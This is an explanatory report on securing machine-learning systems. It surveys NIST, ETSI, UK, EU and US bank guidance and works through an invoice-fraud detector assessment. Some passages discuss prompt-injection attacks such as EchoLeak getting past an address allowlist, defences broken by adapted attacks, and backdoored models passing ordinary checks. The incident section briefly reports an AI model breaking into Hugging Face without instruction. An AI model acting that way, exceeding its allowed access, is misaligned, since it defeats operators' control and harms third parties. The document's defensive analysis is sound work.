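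In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a related result about a gatekeeper that decides whether a program written by an AI assistant may run. Watching programs run can reveal any that break the rule, but no set of checkable rules can confirm every safe program. For example, suppose a program looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is true. Pérez-Acle notes that this is a worst case and gives no probability of harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, such difficult cases were not typical, so an operator would mainly meet them if an attacker constructed them. A gatekeeper can avoid the problem by keeping a checkable list that includes every program it must allow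 and none that it must refuse, without judging the rest.

### Cost and permissions

Experiments support Vassilev's practical conclusion better than the proof does, since Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences they tested. Vassilev's advice, as NIST summarises it, is to have test teams look for new adversarial prompts before attackers do, update the guardrails continuously, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers.

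Even a correct proof that a successful prompt exists would not show how hard it is to find. Every encrypted file has a key, but companies still rely on 128-bit encryption because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys to try. Finding a successful prompt injection is much easier. If an email costs an attacker a tenth of a penny and stolen data is worth £1,000, the attack is profitable as long as more than one email in a million succeeds. A filter that reduces the success rate from 5 to 0.05 per cent cuts the number of thefts a hundredfold but still leaves the attacker a large profit. Updates alone are therefore unlikely to deter someone who can send many emails. Limiting what a successful email can obtain works better because it reduces the value of each theft.

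Limiting permissions also avoids the need to recognise every malicious prompt. Vassilev counts approval steps and rules on actions among the guardrails, but a rule that blocks all outgoing requests once the assistant has read outside mail applies whether the email is malicious or harmless. Such a rule can still contain mistakes, and EchoLeak got past Microsoft's list of approved addresses. However, engineers can find and close a gap in a short list of addresses, while an attacker can reword an email endlessly. Permissions also change as providers connect their assistants to more tools and data, so an operator should repeat the test for outgoing requests after each change.

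## What security standards and laws ask of machine-learning components

Official documents on AI security recommend most of the measures that would have helped in these cases, such as least privilege, an inventory of packages and a tested way to return to an earlier version. But as of December 2026, few operators are legally required to follow this advice. The most detailed documents are voluntary or unfinished. The security rules in the main law, the EU AI Act, do not yet apply, and when they do, they will not cover most spam filters or malware detectors.

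Recent US documents also call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI". According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal departments and agencies to use these terms instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The name applies regardless of how capable a system is, so even a simple spam filter can be an "SI system". NIST has not changed its earlier publications, so anyone searching for its guidance needs to try both names.

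### NIST's taxonomy, overlays and framework

On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft of SP 2400-102, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), sorts attacks by the type of model, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An operator needs much the same information for a threat model. The draft also describes ways to prevent attacks or manage their consequences.

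The previous edition, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025), concentrated on predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI, according to HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*. The new draft focuses on agents, which use tools to carry out tasks by themselves, and adds a separate index of attacks on them (NIST, 2026). The operator of an office assistant could work through this index when writing a threat model. The operator of a spam filter has less reason to switch editions, because the 2025 one already covers poisoning and manipulated inputs.

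The taxonomy imposes no duties, and it covers attacks, not drift or accidental faults. It is most useful in contracts. If a company requires its vendor to test for "evasion", both can refer to the same definition, though they should say which edition they mean while the new one is still a draft.

NIST's control overlays are meant to give more practical instructions. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, such as those for access rights, backups and logging. US federal agencies must choose controls from it for their systems, and many companies use it voluntarily. An overlay adapts part of the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST plans five overlays, for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. They will cover training data, model weights and configuration settings as well as whole systems.

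NIST has made slow progress on the overlays. It released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. NIST (2026) intends to include the outline's content in two later reports. The project page still listed no full public draft when NIST last updated it on 20 October. For now, operators have to work out how the ordinary catalogue applies to a model.

The Cybersecurity Framework is broader and less detailed. Version 2.0 divides security work into six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. It is voluntary and describes results, such as knowing which systems an organisation has, without prescribing how to achieve them. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide for organisations of any size, connects these functions with the register of risks that senior managers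 review. A bank could then list "fraud detector misses a new type of fraud" beside "data centre floods" and compare what it spends on each. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity*, NIST is also adapting the framework to AI in a draft Cyber AI Profile, which the overlays will complement.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 voluntary principles. The government submitted them to ETSI, a European standards organisation, which adopted them almost word for word as the standard EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. The UK government plans to update its code to match, according to its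 *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*.

Both documents are useful to operators because they state who is responsible for each measure. A "system operator" is any organisation that deploys AI in its own infrastructure, even if it bought the model. "Shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation. Neither creates a legal duty, but a customer can make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. Several of its measures apply directly to the earlier cases:

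| What the operator does | Status in the standard | Case where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps an inventory of assets and their connections | Required | Finding which keys the LiteLLM malware could reach |
| Gives an AI system only the permissions it needs | Required | EchoLeak |
| Re-runs evaluations on released models it intends to use | Required | Updates that make a malware detector miss old malware |
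| Writes, tests and maintains incident and recovery plans | Required | Cloudflare's outage |
| Makes sure it can restore a known good state | Recommended | Cloudflare's outage, faulty spam models |
| Uses independent security testers | Recommended | Prompt-injection defences that failed against adapted attacks |

A recovery plan is compulsory but the ability to restore a working version is not, even though restoring an old feature file ended Cloudflare's outage. Operators would benefit from treating both as requirements.

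ETSI also requires developers and operators to make sure that AI systems can withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and system failures, but it gives no measure of how well the systems must withstand them. Most of the other provisions concern attacks. Data drift appears only as a possible cause of strange behaviour that an operator might find in its logs.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* legally requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. This duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system. ETSI notes that an operator can also become a provider by changing a system.

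The article covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults that arise inside the system or in its environment, and providers may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this. Systems must also resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article mentions poisoning, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. It does not name prompt injection or drift, but an email that changes an assistant's answer alters its output, and a model that becomes less accurate as its environment changes is not performing consistently.

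Providers of systems that continue to learn in use must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The sepsis alarm had a similar problem, because its alerts changed the labels that hospitals used to judge it.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Annex III includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and its original date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Annex I covers products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

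Few of the components in the earlier cases would be high-risk. Annex III lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts financial fraud detection, and the act's introduction says that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure. The 2026 amendment also narrows "safety component" to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A sepsis alarm sold in Europe would probably count as a medical device and come under Article 15 in August 2028. An office assistant would not normally be high-risk, but it could become so if an employer used it to rank job applicants.

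### Bank rules for models

Banks were managing models as assets long before governments wrote guides to AI security. On 4 April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The agencies asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and have each one validated by people who had not developed it. The validators were to examine the reasoning behind the model, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. The guidance applied to any quantitative method that turned data into estimates, whether or not it used machine learning.

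The sepsis alarm did much worse in Michigan's test than Epic had reported, which shows why independent validation is useful. A hospital that followed the banks' practice would have run such a test before relying on the alarm.

US regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance still covers validation, monitoring and models bought from vendors, but regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) contains the same threshold.

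The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* confirms that the guidance does apply to other AI models. It therefore covers a bank's fraud detector but not an assistant that reads customers' emails. It also excludes fixed rules, including any that take over when the fraud detector fails. The regulators plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

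The documents differ in force and in the disturbances they cover:

| Document | Force in December 2026 | Whom it addresses | Attacks | Drift | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST attack taxonomy | Draft of a voluntary reference | People who build, run or govern AI | Yes | No | No |
| NIST control overlays | No full draft yet | Users and developers of AI | Yes | Unclear | Partly |
| Cybersecurity Framework | Voluntary guide | Any organisation | Yes | Not specifically | Partly |
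| UK code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Developers, operators and holders of data | Yes | If it affects security | Partly |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, applies from 2027 or 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes | By implication | Yes |
| US bank guidance | Guidance without enforcement | Mainly large banks | No | Yes | Errors in the model |

The bank guidance and the ETSI standard have nearly opposite gaps. A bank that followed only the guidance could validate a fraud detector thoroughly on last year's payments without testing whether a criminal could evade it. A company that followed only the ETSI standard could test for evasion but miss a slow loss of accuracy unrelated to security.

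### Monitoring after deployment

Most of these documents call for monitoring a system after deployment, but for different purposes. The System and Information Integrity (SI) family in the SP 800-53 catalogue includes SI-4, a system monitoring control for detecting attacks and unauthorised connections. The Cybersecurity Framework's Detect function covers finding anomalies and signs of a break-in. Neither specifically calls for checking whether a model's answers are still correct. NIST's taxonomy doesn't require monitoring, but it can help an operator decide which attacks to look for.

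ETSI requires operators to log what the system and its users do. It only recommends that they analyse these logs to check that the model still produces the desired outputs and to detect sudden or gradual changes that could affect security. An operator could therefore meet the requirement without ever examining the logs.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring them once they are on the market. The Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for this plan and will instead publish guidance by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Operators of these systems must keep the logs for at least six months and monitor the systems according to the provider's instructions, so they depend on the provider to explain what a failure would look like.

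The banks' version is the strictest about accuracy. SR 11-7 called for banks to check for drift, meaning changes in products, customers or markets that made it necessary to adjust or replace a model. The 2026 guidance still calls for comparing predictions with outcomes. However, outcomes for a loan model can take years to arrive, and this check alone would be too slow for a spam filter.

If a bot detector gave every request a score of zero, as Cloudflare's old proxy did, its operator could meet ETSI's logging requirement without noticing the fault, and a search for intruders would find none. None of these documents specifies an alarm on the distribution of scores or sets a time limit for detecting a fault, so the operator has to choose the measurement, the alarm limit and the person who responds. NIST cites Vassilev's impossibility argument to support continuous monitoring and updating, but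 its advice also leaves these choices to the operator.

### Official advice on incidents

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but it may also apply to those that deploy them. The practices include letting an agent reach only a short list of network addresses, building a way to stop it quickly, holding drills, and checking that the monitors work and are secure.

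The agencies distinguish two kinds of incident. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target. If nobody told the OpenAI model to break into Hugging Face in July, the event was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. Actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed, because the attacker gave the instruction. An attack like EchoLeak is therefore a cybersecurity incident.

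Some serious failures fit neither definition. When the sepsis alarm began issuing far more alerts in 2020, no agent had exceeded its instructions and nobody had broken into a system or violated a security policy. A hospital whose incident plan used only these definitions might not have treated the problem as an incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people, takes a wider view that includes malfunctions and misuse. It proposes updating SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response. Until the guide is updated, operators should define an incident by its effect, for example "the model's answers are no longer reliable enough to act on", so that staff can respond before they know the cause.

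### Whether AI needs its own controls

Britain and ETSI believe that AI needs its own security requirements. ETSI (2026) calls AI a distinct challenge, citing data poisoning, indirect prompt injection and complicated data management. The best argument for this view is that a machine-learning component can pass an ordinary security check and still be compromised. For example, a model with a backdoor can have a valid signature, a matching hash and no malicious code, and an email that hijacks an assistant can come from a legitimate account and contain no malware.

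The argument for ordinary controls is that ordinary weaknesses usually cause the failures. A database query brought down Cloudflare's bot detector, and attackers got into LiteLLM through an unpinned scanner and later through a key that nobody had revoked. Researchers also matched every step of EchoLeak to a control in a standard catalogue. Organisations already have staff, software and audits for such controls, and a separate AI programme could take money from this work without fixing the more common weaknesses. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes how NIST is following this approach by building its AI guidance on existing resources.

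In practice, the two sides differ less than they seem to. The UK government tells readers to treat its AI code as an addendum to its code for ordinary software, and most of ETSI's requirements for operators would also suit ordinary software such as a payroll system. Machine learning mainly changes the evidence needed to show that a control works. Testing before deployment is an old rule, for example, but tests of a spam filter have to include messages rewritten to evade it. An ordinary control catalogue with specific tests for models would satisfy both sides, provided that NIST finishes the overlays and includes such tests.

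### "Appropriate" robustness and the burden on small operators

Article 15 does not define an "appropriate" level of robustness and only directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. They want to bring the law's terms closer to those of machine-learning research and hope their analysis will inform the missing standards and benchmarks.

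Test results can depend on which attacks are used, as they did for the prompt-injection defences that stopped fixed attacks but not adapted ones. A provider could truthfully report only the results for fixed attacks. Article 15 does not specify whether to test with fixed or adapted attacks, how much an attacker may change, or what success rate is acceptable.

There is good reason not to set a single number in law, because the right level depends on how common and how costly attacks are, as the break-even calculation showed. A limit that suited a medical device would make little sense for a system that sorts job applications, and new attacks would soon make it outdated. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* instead proposes tests for deciding whether a provider's measures are in proportion to the risk. Technical standards could add detail, and a provider that follows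 an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the parts of the law it covers. Until such standards exist, a buyer can ask which attacks the provider tried, whether the testers adapted them to the defence, and how many succeeded.

Overlapping documents are a particular problem for small operators. A small supplier with customers in Britain, the EU and the United States could have to describe the same backups and access rights in three formats. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity* describes a discussion of the UK code that covered harmonising it with NIST's and ETSI's work to avoid duplicated effort. Governments have responded in part. The UK government says it commissioned a guide to implementing its code, particularly for small and medium-sized firms. The EU is extending some of its relief for small firms to slightly larger ones, and the Commission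 may now limit requirements that duplicate equally strict rules for particular products.

Some requirements are difficult for a small company in any format. ETSI asks every operator to re-run evaluations on the models it plans to use, but a firm of 40 people that rents an AI office assistant can't examine the provider's model in any depth. It can run the two harmless email tests for prompt injection, ask the provider for its own results and keep a record of both. ETSI lets operators consider cost when choosing controls, so such a firm could reasonably focus mostly on restricting what the assistant can read and send.

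## An assessment worked through for an invoice-fraud detector

Standards leave operators to choose their own measurements, alarm limits and fallbacks, so this section follows one invented company through those choices. Its figures are also invented, but most of the methods come from published work. The company receives 20,000 supplier invoices a month, of which 100 (0.5 per cent) are fraudulent. Some bill for goods that never arrived, and others copy a real supplier's invoice but give the fraudster's bank account. A model scores every invoice and holds suspicious ones until a clerk has checked them. It holds 500 a month, 80 of them fraudulent and 420 legitimate, and releases the other 20 fraudulent invoices for payment. Its recall is therefore 80 per cent and its precision 16 per cent.

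### A checklist and an asset register

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) lists 28 tests for machine-learning systems, based on experience at Google. The list is still a quick way to find large gaps. Even at Google, no single test was used by more than 80 per cent of the teams surveyed. The invoice company tries the 21 tests on data, model development and infrastructure, and passes nine. Its worst gap is that nobody has tried to restore an earlier version of the model. A perfect score would not make the company safe, because Breck and colleagues deliberately left out general software practices.

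The company then writes its asset register. Zhang and colleagues, whose SecMLOps framework adds security work to every stage of a model's life, sort assets into data, models and algorithms. In their case study, a system that detects pedestrians, this sorting helped the team to list a piece of matching code that it might otherwise have overlooked. The invoice company makes a similar discovery about the program that reads scanned invoices:

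| Asset | Version | Owner | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice archive with fraud labels | Snapshot of 30 September | Accounts department | Trains the model |
| Suppliers' bank details | Live database | Purchasing | Supplies the feature "new bank account" |
| Program that reads scans | 4.2, with hash | Outside vendor | Supplies every feature taken from a scan |
| Model file and threshold | 7, with hash | Data analyst | Decides which invoices to hold |
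| Scoring server | Build 112 | IT | Reads invoices, cannot start payments |
| Payment system | Vendor's current release | Treasury | Pays every invoice that nobody holds |

The register also shows that purchasing can reorganise the supplier database, which the model depends on, without telling the analyst. Purchasing agrees to give two weeks' notice of changes.

### What each error costs

The company estimates from its records that a missed fraud costs £2,000 on average, after any money the bank recovers. Holding a legitimate invoice costs £40, of which £10 is for 15 minutes of a clerk's time and the rest is for late fees, lost discounts and annoyed suppliers. In a normal month, the 20 missed frauds cost £40,000 and the 420 unnecessary holds cost £16,800.

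The cost comparison is the same as for a bot detector that fails. Holding an invoice is worthwhile when the probability p that it is fraudulent exceeds £40 / (£2,000 + £40), or about 2 per cent. This threshold falls as the potential loss rises, from 17 per cent for a loss of £200 to 0.08 per cent for a loss of £50,000. An invoice that the model has released still has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being fraudulent, so a clerk should check any invoice above roughly £39,000 whatever its score. Without the model, the same calculation would justify checking every invoice above about £8,000. Both limits assume that fraud is as common among large invoices as among small ones, which the accounts department should verify.

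### The threat model

The company's security team writes one paragraph:

*An outsider wants us to pay money into an account that the outsider controls. This person knows some of our suppliers and what their invoices look like, and may have broken into a supplier's mailbox. The outsider can send us any invoice but cannot see its score, and learns only whether we pay, usually after 30 days. We assume 20 attempts per fraud, because more would probably lead a bank to close the account. An employee who approves invoices might help. We leave out anyone who can already start payments, since that person does not need to fool the model.*

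The team checks for omissions using STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). Zhang and colleagues also used STRIDE, rating the likelihood and impact of each kind of threat for 16 parts of their pedestrian detector. Their ratings came from discussions among specialists, so another team might well have rated the threats differently.

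The list still reveals two problems not covered in the paragraph. A clerk can release a held invoice without leaving a record, so the company starts logging the name of the clerk who releases each one. A fraudster could also send 300 odd-looking invoices in a week so that tired clerks approve held invoices without checking them properly. The company therefore limits how many invoices it accepts from a new sender.

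### Service objectives

A service objective is a measurable target for how well a service must work. IT departments usually set one for availability, but a fraud detector also needs targets for correctness:

| Objective | Target | What the target allows per month |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 99.9% of invoices have a score before the daily payment run | 20 invoices without a score |
| Missed fraud | Recall of at least 75% over 12 months | 25 missed frauds |
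| Unnecessary holds | At most 2.5% of legitimate invoices | 497 legitimate invoices held |
| Delay | Clerks decide 95% of holds within two working days | 25 late decisions out of 500 |

Twenty unscored invoices contain 0.1 frauds on average, an expected loss of £200. If recall falls from 80 to 75 per cent, the company loses an extra £10,000 a month. The company would therefore gain little from a more reliable server and should spend the money on finding more fraud.

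The targets are a matter of judgement. Naveed and colleagues found nine publications that cited the lack of accepted standards for monitoring machine learning as a problem, and only two that addressed it. The company chose 75 per cent because it could absorb the loss from 25 missed frauds a month.

### Auditing the decisions

Clerks check every held invoice, so the company knows how many holds were unnecessary. It doesn't know how many frauds the model released. Suppose auditors examine 300 random invoices from the whole month and find that the model was right about all of them. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting

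(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

gives p = 0.99 per cent, so the auditors can be 95 per cent confident of an error rate below about 1 per cent, as with the 300 malware files. For other sample sizes, a good approximation to the limit is 3 divided by the number of checks.

This result gives little assurance that the detector catches fraud. One per cent of 20,000 invoices is 200, twice the number of frauds, so a model that missed every fraud would still be within the limit. The 300 sampled invoices contain only 1.5 frauds on average, and 22 per cent of such samples contain none, so a broken detector that released every invoice would pass the audit about one time in five.

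Auditors can do better by checking only released invoices and concentrating on those that the model nearly held. Suppose 1,000 of the 19,500 released invoices have scores just below the threshold and contain 18 of the 20 missed frauds. The auditors check 200 of these and 100 of the other 18,500. In a typical month they find:

| Score | Released | Checked | Frauds found | Invoices each check represents | Estimated missed frauds |
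|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 200 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Lower | 18,500 | 100 | 0 | 185 | 0 |

With the weights applied, the estimate is 20 missed frauds among the 19,500 released invoices, so recall is 80 / (80 + 20), or 80 per cent. Ignoring the weights and simply scaling up the 4 frauds found in 300 checks would give 260 missed frauds, 13 times the true number.

The auditors now find an average of 3.6 missed frauds a month, compared with 0.3 if they had chosen 300 released invoices at random. The standard error of the estimate, its typical distance from the truth, falls from 36 missed frauds to 21, which is still as large as the number the auditors want to measure. A year of audits narrows the estimate of recall to roughly 75 to 85 per cent, so the company's target covers 12 months.

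Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring invoices. If the auditors found a single fraud among them, it would count as 185 frauds, and estimated recall would drop to 28 per cent. They should then check several hundred more low-scoring invoices before drawing a conclusion. Moving 80 checks from the near misses to the low-scoring invoices would reduce the standard error to about 18, but the auditors would find only two frauds a month to learn from.

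Sampling in groups does not require a good model. According to *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because people make the final decision on each sampled item.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) refine the method in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They sample each group in proportion to its size, but within a group they pick likely errors more often and give those invoices less weight to compensate. An invoice three times as likely to be picked as the group's average counts a third as much. Every invoice needs some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out some errors.

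They tested this on 342,035 cases from a company's own data, with an error rate of 0.44 per cent. Labelling 500 cases gave an estimate as precise as labelling about 3,200 chosen at random. The gain depends on how well the model's scores predict its errors. On a small set of breast-cancer data, favouring likely errors without grouping did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined method was 1.65 times as efficient. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) warns that few methods suit rare categories when very few cases can be labelled, so the invoice company should not expect a sixfold gain from 300 labels.

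At half an hour each, the checks take 150 hours a month and cost £6,000. If the auditors check invoices before they are paid, the 3.6 frauds they find save £7,200, which roughly covers the cost of the audit. The company also mixes 100 made-up frauds into each quarter's invoices. If the model holds 80 of them, its recall on such frauds is probably between 72 and 88 per cent. This test is quicker than the audit but covers only the kinds of fraud that the company thought to include.

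### Tests before release

The analyst trains the model on invoices up to the end of June and tests it on those from July to September, which include 300 known frauds. These labels are fairly complete by December, because most suppliers whose money went to a fraudster have reported the missing payment by then. Fraudulent invoices for goods that never arrived may still be undiscovered, in which case the measured recall is too high.

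| Test | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Newer invoices than the training data | 240 of 300 frauds held | Accept |
| Random split, for comparison | 91% of frauds held | Ignore, because similar frauds are in the training data |
| Invoices in foreign currencies | 22 of 40 frauds held | Lower the threshold for these invoices |
| Simple rule: new bank account, or over £8,000 | 165 of 300 frauds held | Keep the rule as a fallback |
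| Model six months old | 71% of frauds held | Retrain every quarter |
| Bank account field empty | Half of the frauds held | Send such invoices to a clerk |
| Amounts in pence instead of pounds | 7,400 invoices held instead of 1,500 | Reject the data file |
| Evasion, 20 attempts per fraud | 15 of 50 frauds get through | Phone the supplier about any new account |

Breck and colleagues recommend several of these tests, including the comparisons with a simple model and with older versions. For each group of inputs, they suggest a fixed limit on errors and a limit on how much worse a new version may perform than the last. They also advise writing down what each field may contain. For an invoice, the amount must be positive, the currency must be on a list and the bank account number must have valid check digits. Software can then reject a file that breaks these rules before it reaches the model.

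The evasion test starts with 50 frauds that the model caught. Testers may reword an invoice, change its layout or split it into smaller ones, but at least 80 per cent of the money must still reach the fraudster. After each attempt they learn only whether the model held the invoice. They get 15 of the 50 frauds past the model, or 30 per cent, so recall under attack is 56 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues require a model to keep at least 80 per cent of its normal performance under specified attacks. This model fails because its recall under attack is below the required 64 per cent. Of the 15 successful frauds, 12 use a bank account that is new to the company. A clerk who calls the supplier on a known number before the first payment would stop those 12, raising recall under attack to 75 per cent. About 150 such calls a month, at £10 each, cost £1,500 and would prevent losses of about £38,000 if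 every fraudster adapted.

The alternative is to make the model itself more robust, which Zhang and colleagues did for pedestrian detection with a combination of four training methods. They report the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over several settings of the detector:

| Attack | Ordinary model | Model with the four defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Tampering with 10% of training labels | 21.7% | 12.8% |
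| One kind of small pixel change | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| Two kinds of pixel change together | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences increased the time per image from 39 to 47 milliseconds. Security monitoring needed another 2.3 gigabytes of memory and 12 to 15 per cent more processor time. An extra eight milliseconds may be too long for a moving car, but would add less than three minutes a month for 20,000 invoices. The loss of accuracy matters more. If the invoice model also missed 1.5 percentage points more fraud, that would cost £3,000 a month, twice as much as the phone calls.

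These results are good evidence that the training methods work against the attacks tested, but the experiments did not examine whether the rest of the framework, such as its eight staff roles, prevents incidents. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their settings would be unsuitable for other applications.

### Alarms

On an average working day the company receives about 950 invoices and holds 24. If holds occur independently, the daily number has a standard deviation of about five, the square root of 24. An alarm set for fewer than 9 or more than 39 holds in a day would then go off by chance about once every two years. But invoices bunch at the end of the month, so those days need their own limits.

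| Measurement | Normal | Alarm | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices without a score at the payment run | 0 or 1 a day | More than 5 | IT |
| Scores of 20 fixed test invoices, every hour | Always the same | Any change | IT |
| Invoices with an empty bank or order field | 3% | 6% in a day | IT |
| Invoices held | 24 a day | Fewer than 9 or more than 39 | Data analyst |
| Frauds among held invoices | 80 a month | Fewer than 60 | Data analyst |
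| Oldest hold without a decision | Under 2 working days | 3 working days | Accounts manager |
| Frauds among audited low scores | 0 | 1 | Data analyst |

The fixed test invoices provide the most precise alarm. This model always gives the same score to the same features, so any change in a score means that someone has altered the model, the feature code or the data it looks up. The test cannot reveal a new type of fraud. To detect that, the company needs the monthly count of frauds among held invoices. If recall fell to 60 per cent, an alarm based on that count would have only about an even chance of going off in the first month, and a low count could also mean that fraudsters had moved elsewhere. Drift statistics on the inputs may give an earlier warning but cannot show which explanation is right.

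Naveed and colleagues advise testing alarm limits on a later period than the one used to set them. The analyst sets the limits from invoices up to June and replays those from July to September, which produces 14 false alarms, nearly all at month-end. Setting separate limits for month-end reduces the false alarms to three. Fifteen of the publications in the review report problems with poorly chosen limits, which can produce so many false alarms that engineers stop paying attention to them.

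Finding the cause of an alarm is harder still. Of the 94 publications in the review, 31 mentioned this problem, more than any other, and few offered tools for it. The review recommends giving each request an identifier that follows it through every part of the system. The company already has invoice numbers, so it only needs to record the features, score, model version and clerk's decision under each one.

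### Fallback and rollback

If the model stops working, the company can pay every invoice (fail open), hold every invoice (fail closed) or use the simple rule from the tests. In a normal month the rule would hold 600 invoices, 55 of them fraudulent.

| Method | Cost of errors per working day |
|---|---|
| Model | £2,700 |
| Simple rule | £5,300 |
| Pay everything | £9,500 |
| Hold everything | £37,900 |

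Most invoices aren't due for weeks, so the company can also wait, an option that a spam filter or bot detector doesn't have. During a failure, it postpones every invoice that isn't due within three days and applies the rule to the rest. The rule has to run on a separate server and use its own copy of suppliers' bank details, or the same fault could disable both the rule and the detector. Zhang and colleagues similarly call for "safe mode" models, prepared in advance, that put security before performance.

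After each release, the previous version runs silently beside the new one for four weeks. The company rolls back if any of these happens:

- A test invoice gets a score that differs from the one approved at release.
- The number of holds is outside its limits on two consecutive days.
- Two confirmed frauds get through that the previous version would have held.

The IT technician on duty may roll back without asking anyone. Only the treasury can stop payments altogether.

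In the first drill, a technician restores the old model file in 12 minutes, but the test invoices get the wrong scores because the feature code has changed since that version. The company then starts storing the feature code, threshold and model file together. The next drill takes 25 minutes and produces the right scores.

Once the service works again, the company rescores every invoice it released during the fault. A three-day fault affects about 2,850 invoices. Most are still unpaid, so clerks can stop any that now look suspicious, and the treasury asks the bank to recall any suspicious payments already made.

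Rolling back the model helps only if the new version caused the problem. If a supplier's data feed is faulty, the company has to disconnect the feed and have clerks check the affected invoices. If fraudsters have invented a new trick, the old model probably misses it too, so the company adds a temporary rule and retrains. Naveed and colleagues propose a catalogue that matches causes to responses in this way. They recommend that software start by suggesting responses, and act by itself only after its suggestions have proved correct.

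### Which steps have evidence behind them

Santhanam (2020), in *Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems*, points out that other programs call a model through the same interfaces as any software component, but that it affects every usual activity of quality management. One reason is that a single wrong answer is not necessarily a defect. An IT team can open a repair ticket for an invoice without a score. It cannot do the same for one missed fraud, because the model normally misses 20 a month. This largely determines which steps an ordinary reliability or security team can take by itself:

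| Step | Can an ordinary team do it alone? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Asset register | Yes | Experience from incidents |
| Cost of errors | Yes, with the accounts department | The company's own records |
| Threat model | Yes | Expert judgement |
| Availability objective | Yes | Established practice |
| Correctness objectives | No | Expert judgement |
| Audit sampling | No, needs someone who knows statistics | Mathematical proof and experiments |
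| Tests on newer data | No | Experiments, mainly on malware |
| Tests with faulty fields | Yes | Experience from incidents |
| Evasion test | Partly, security testers can write the frauds | Experiments, but the number of attempts is a judgement |
| Alarms on missing scores and fields | Yes | Established practice |
| Alarms on correctness | No | Mostly expert judgement |
| Fallback and rollback | Yes | Experience from incidents |

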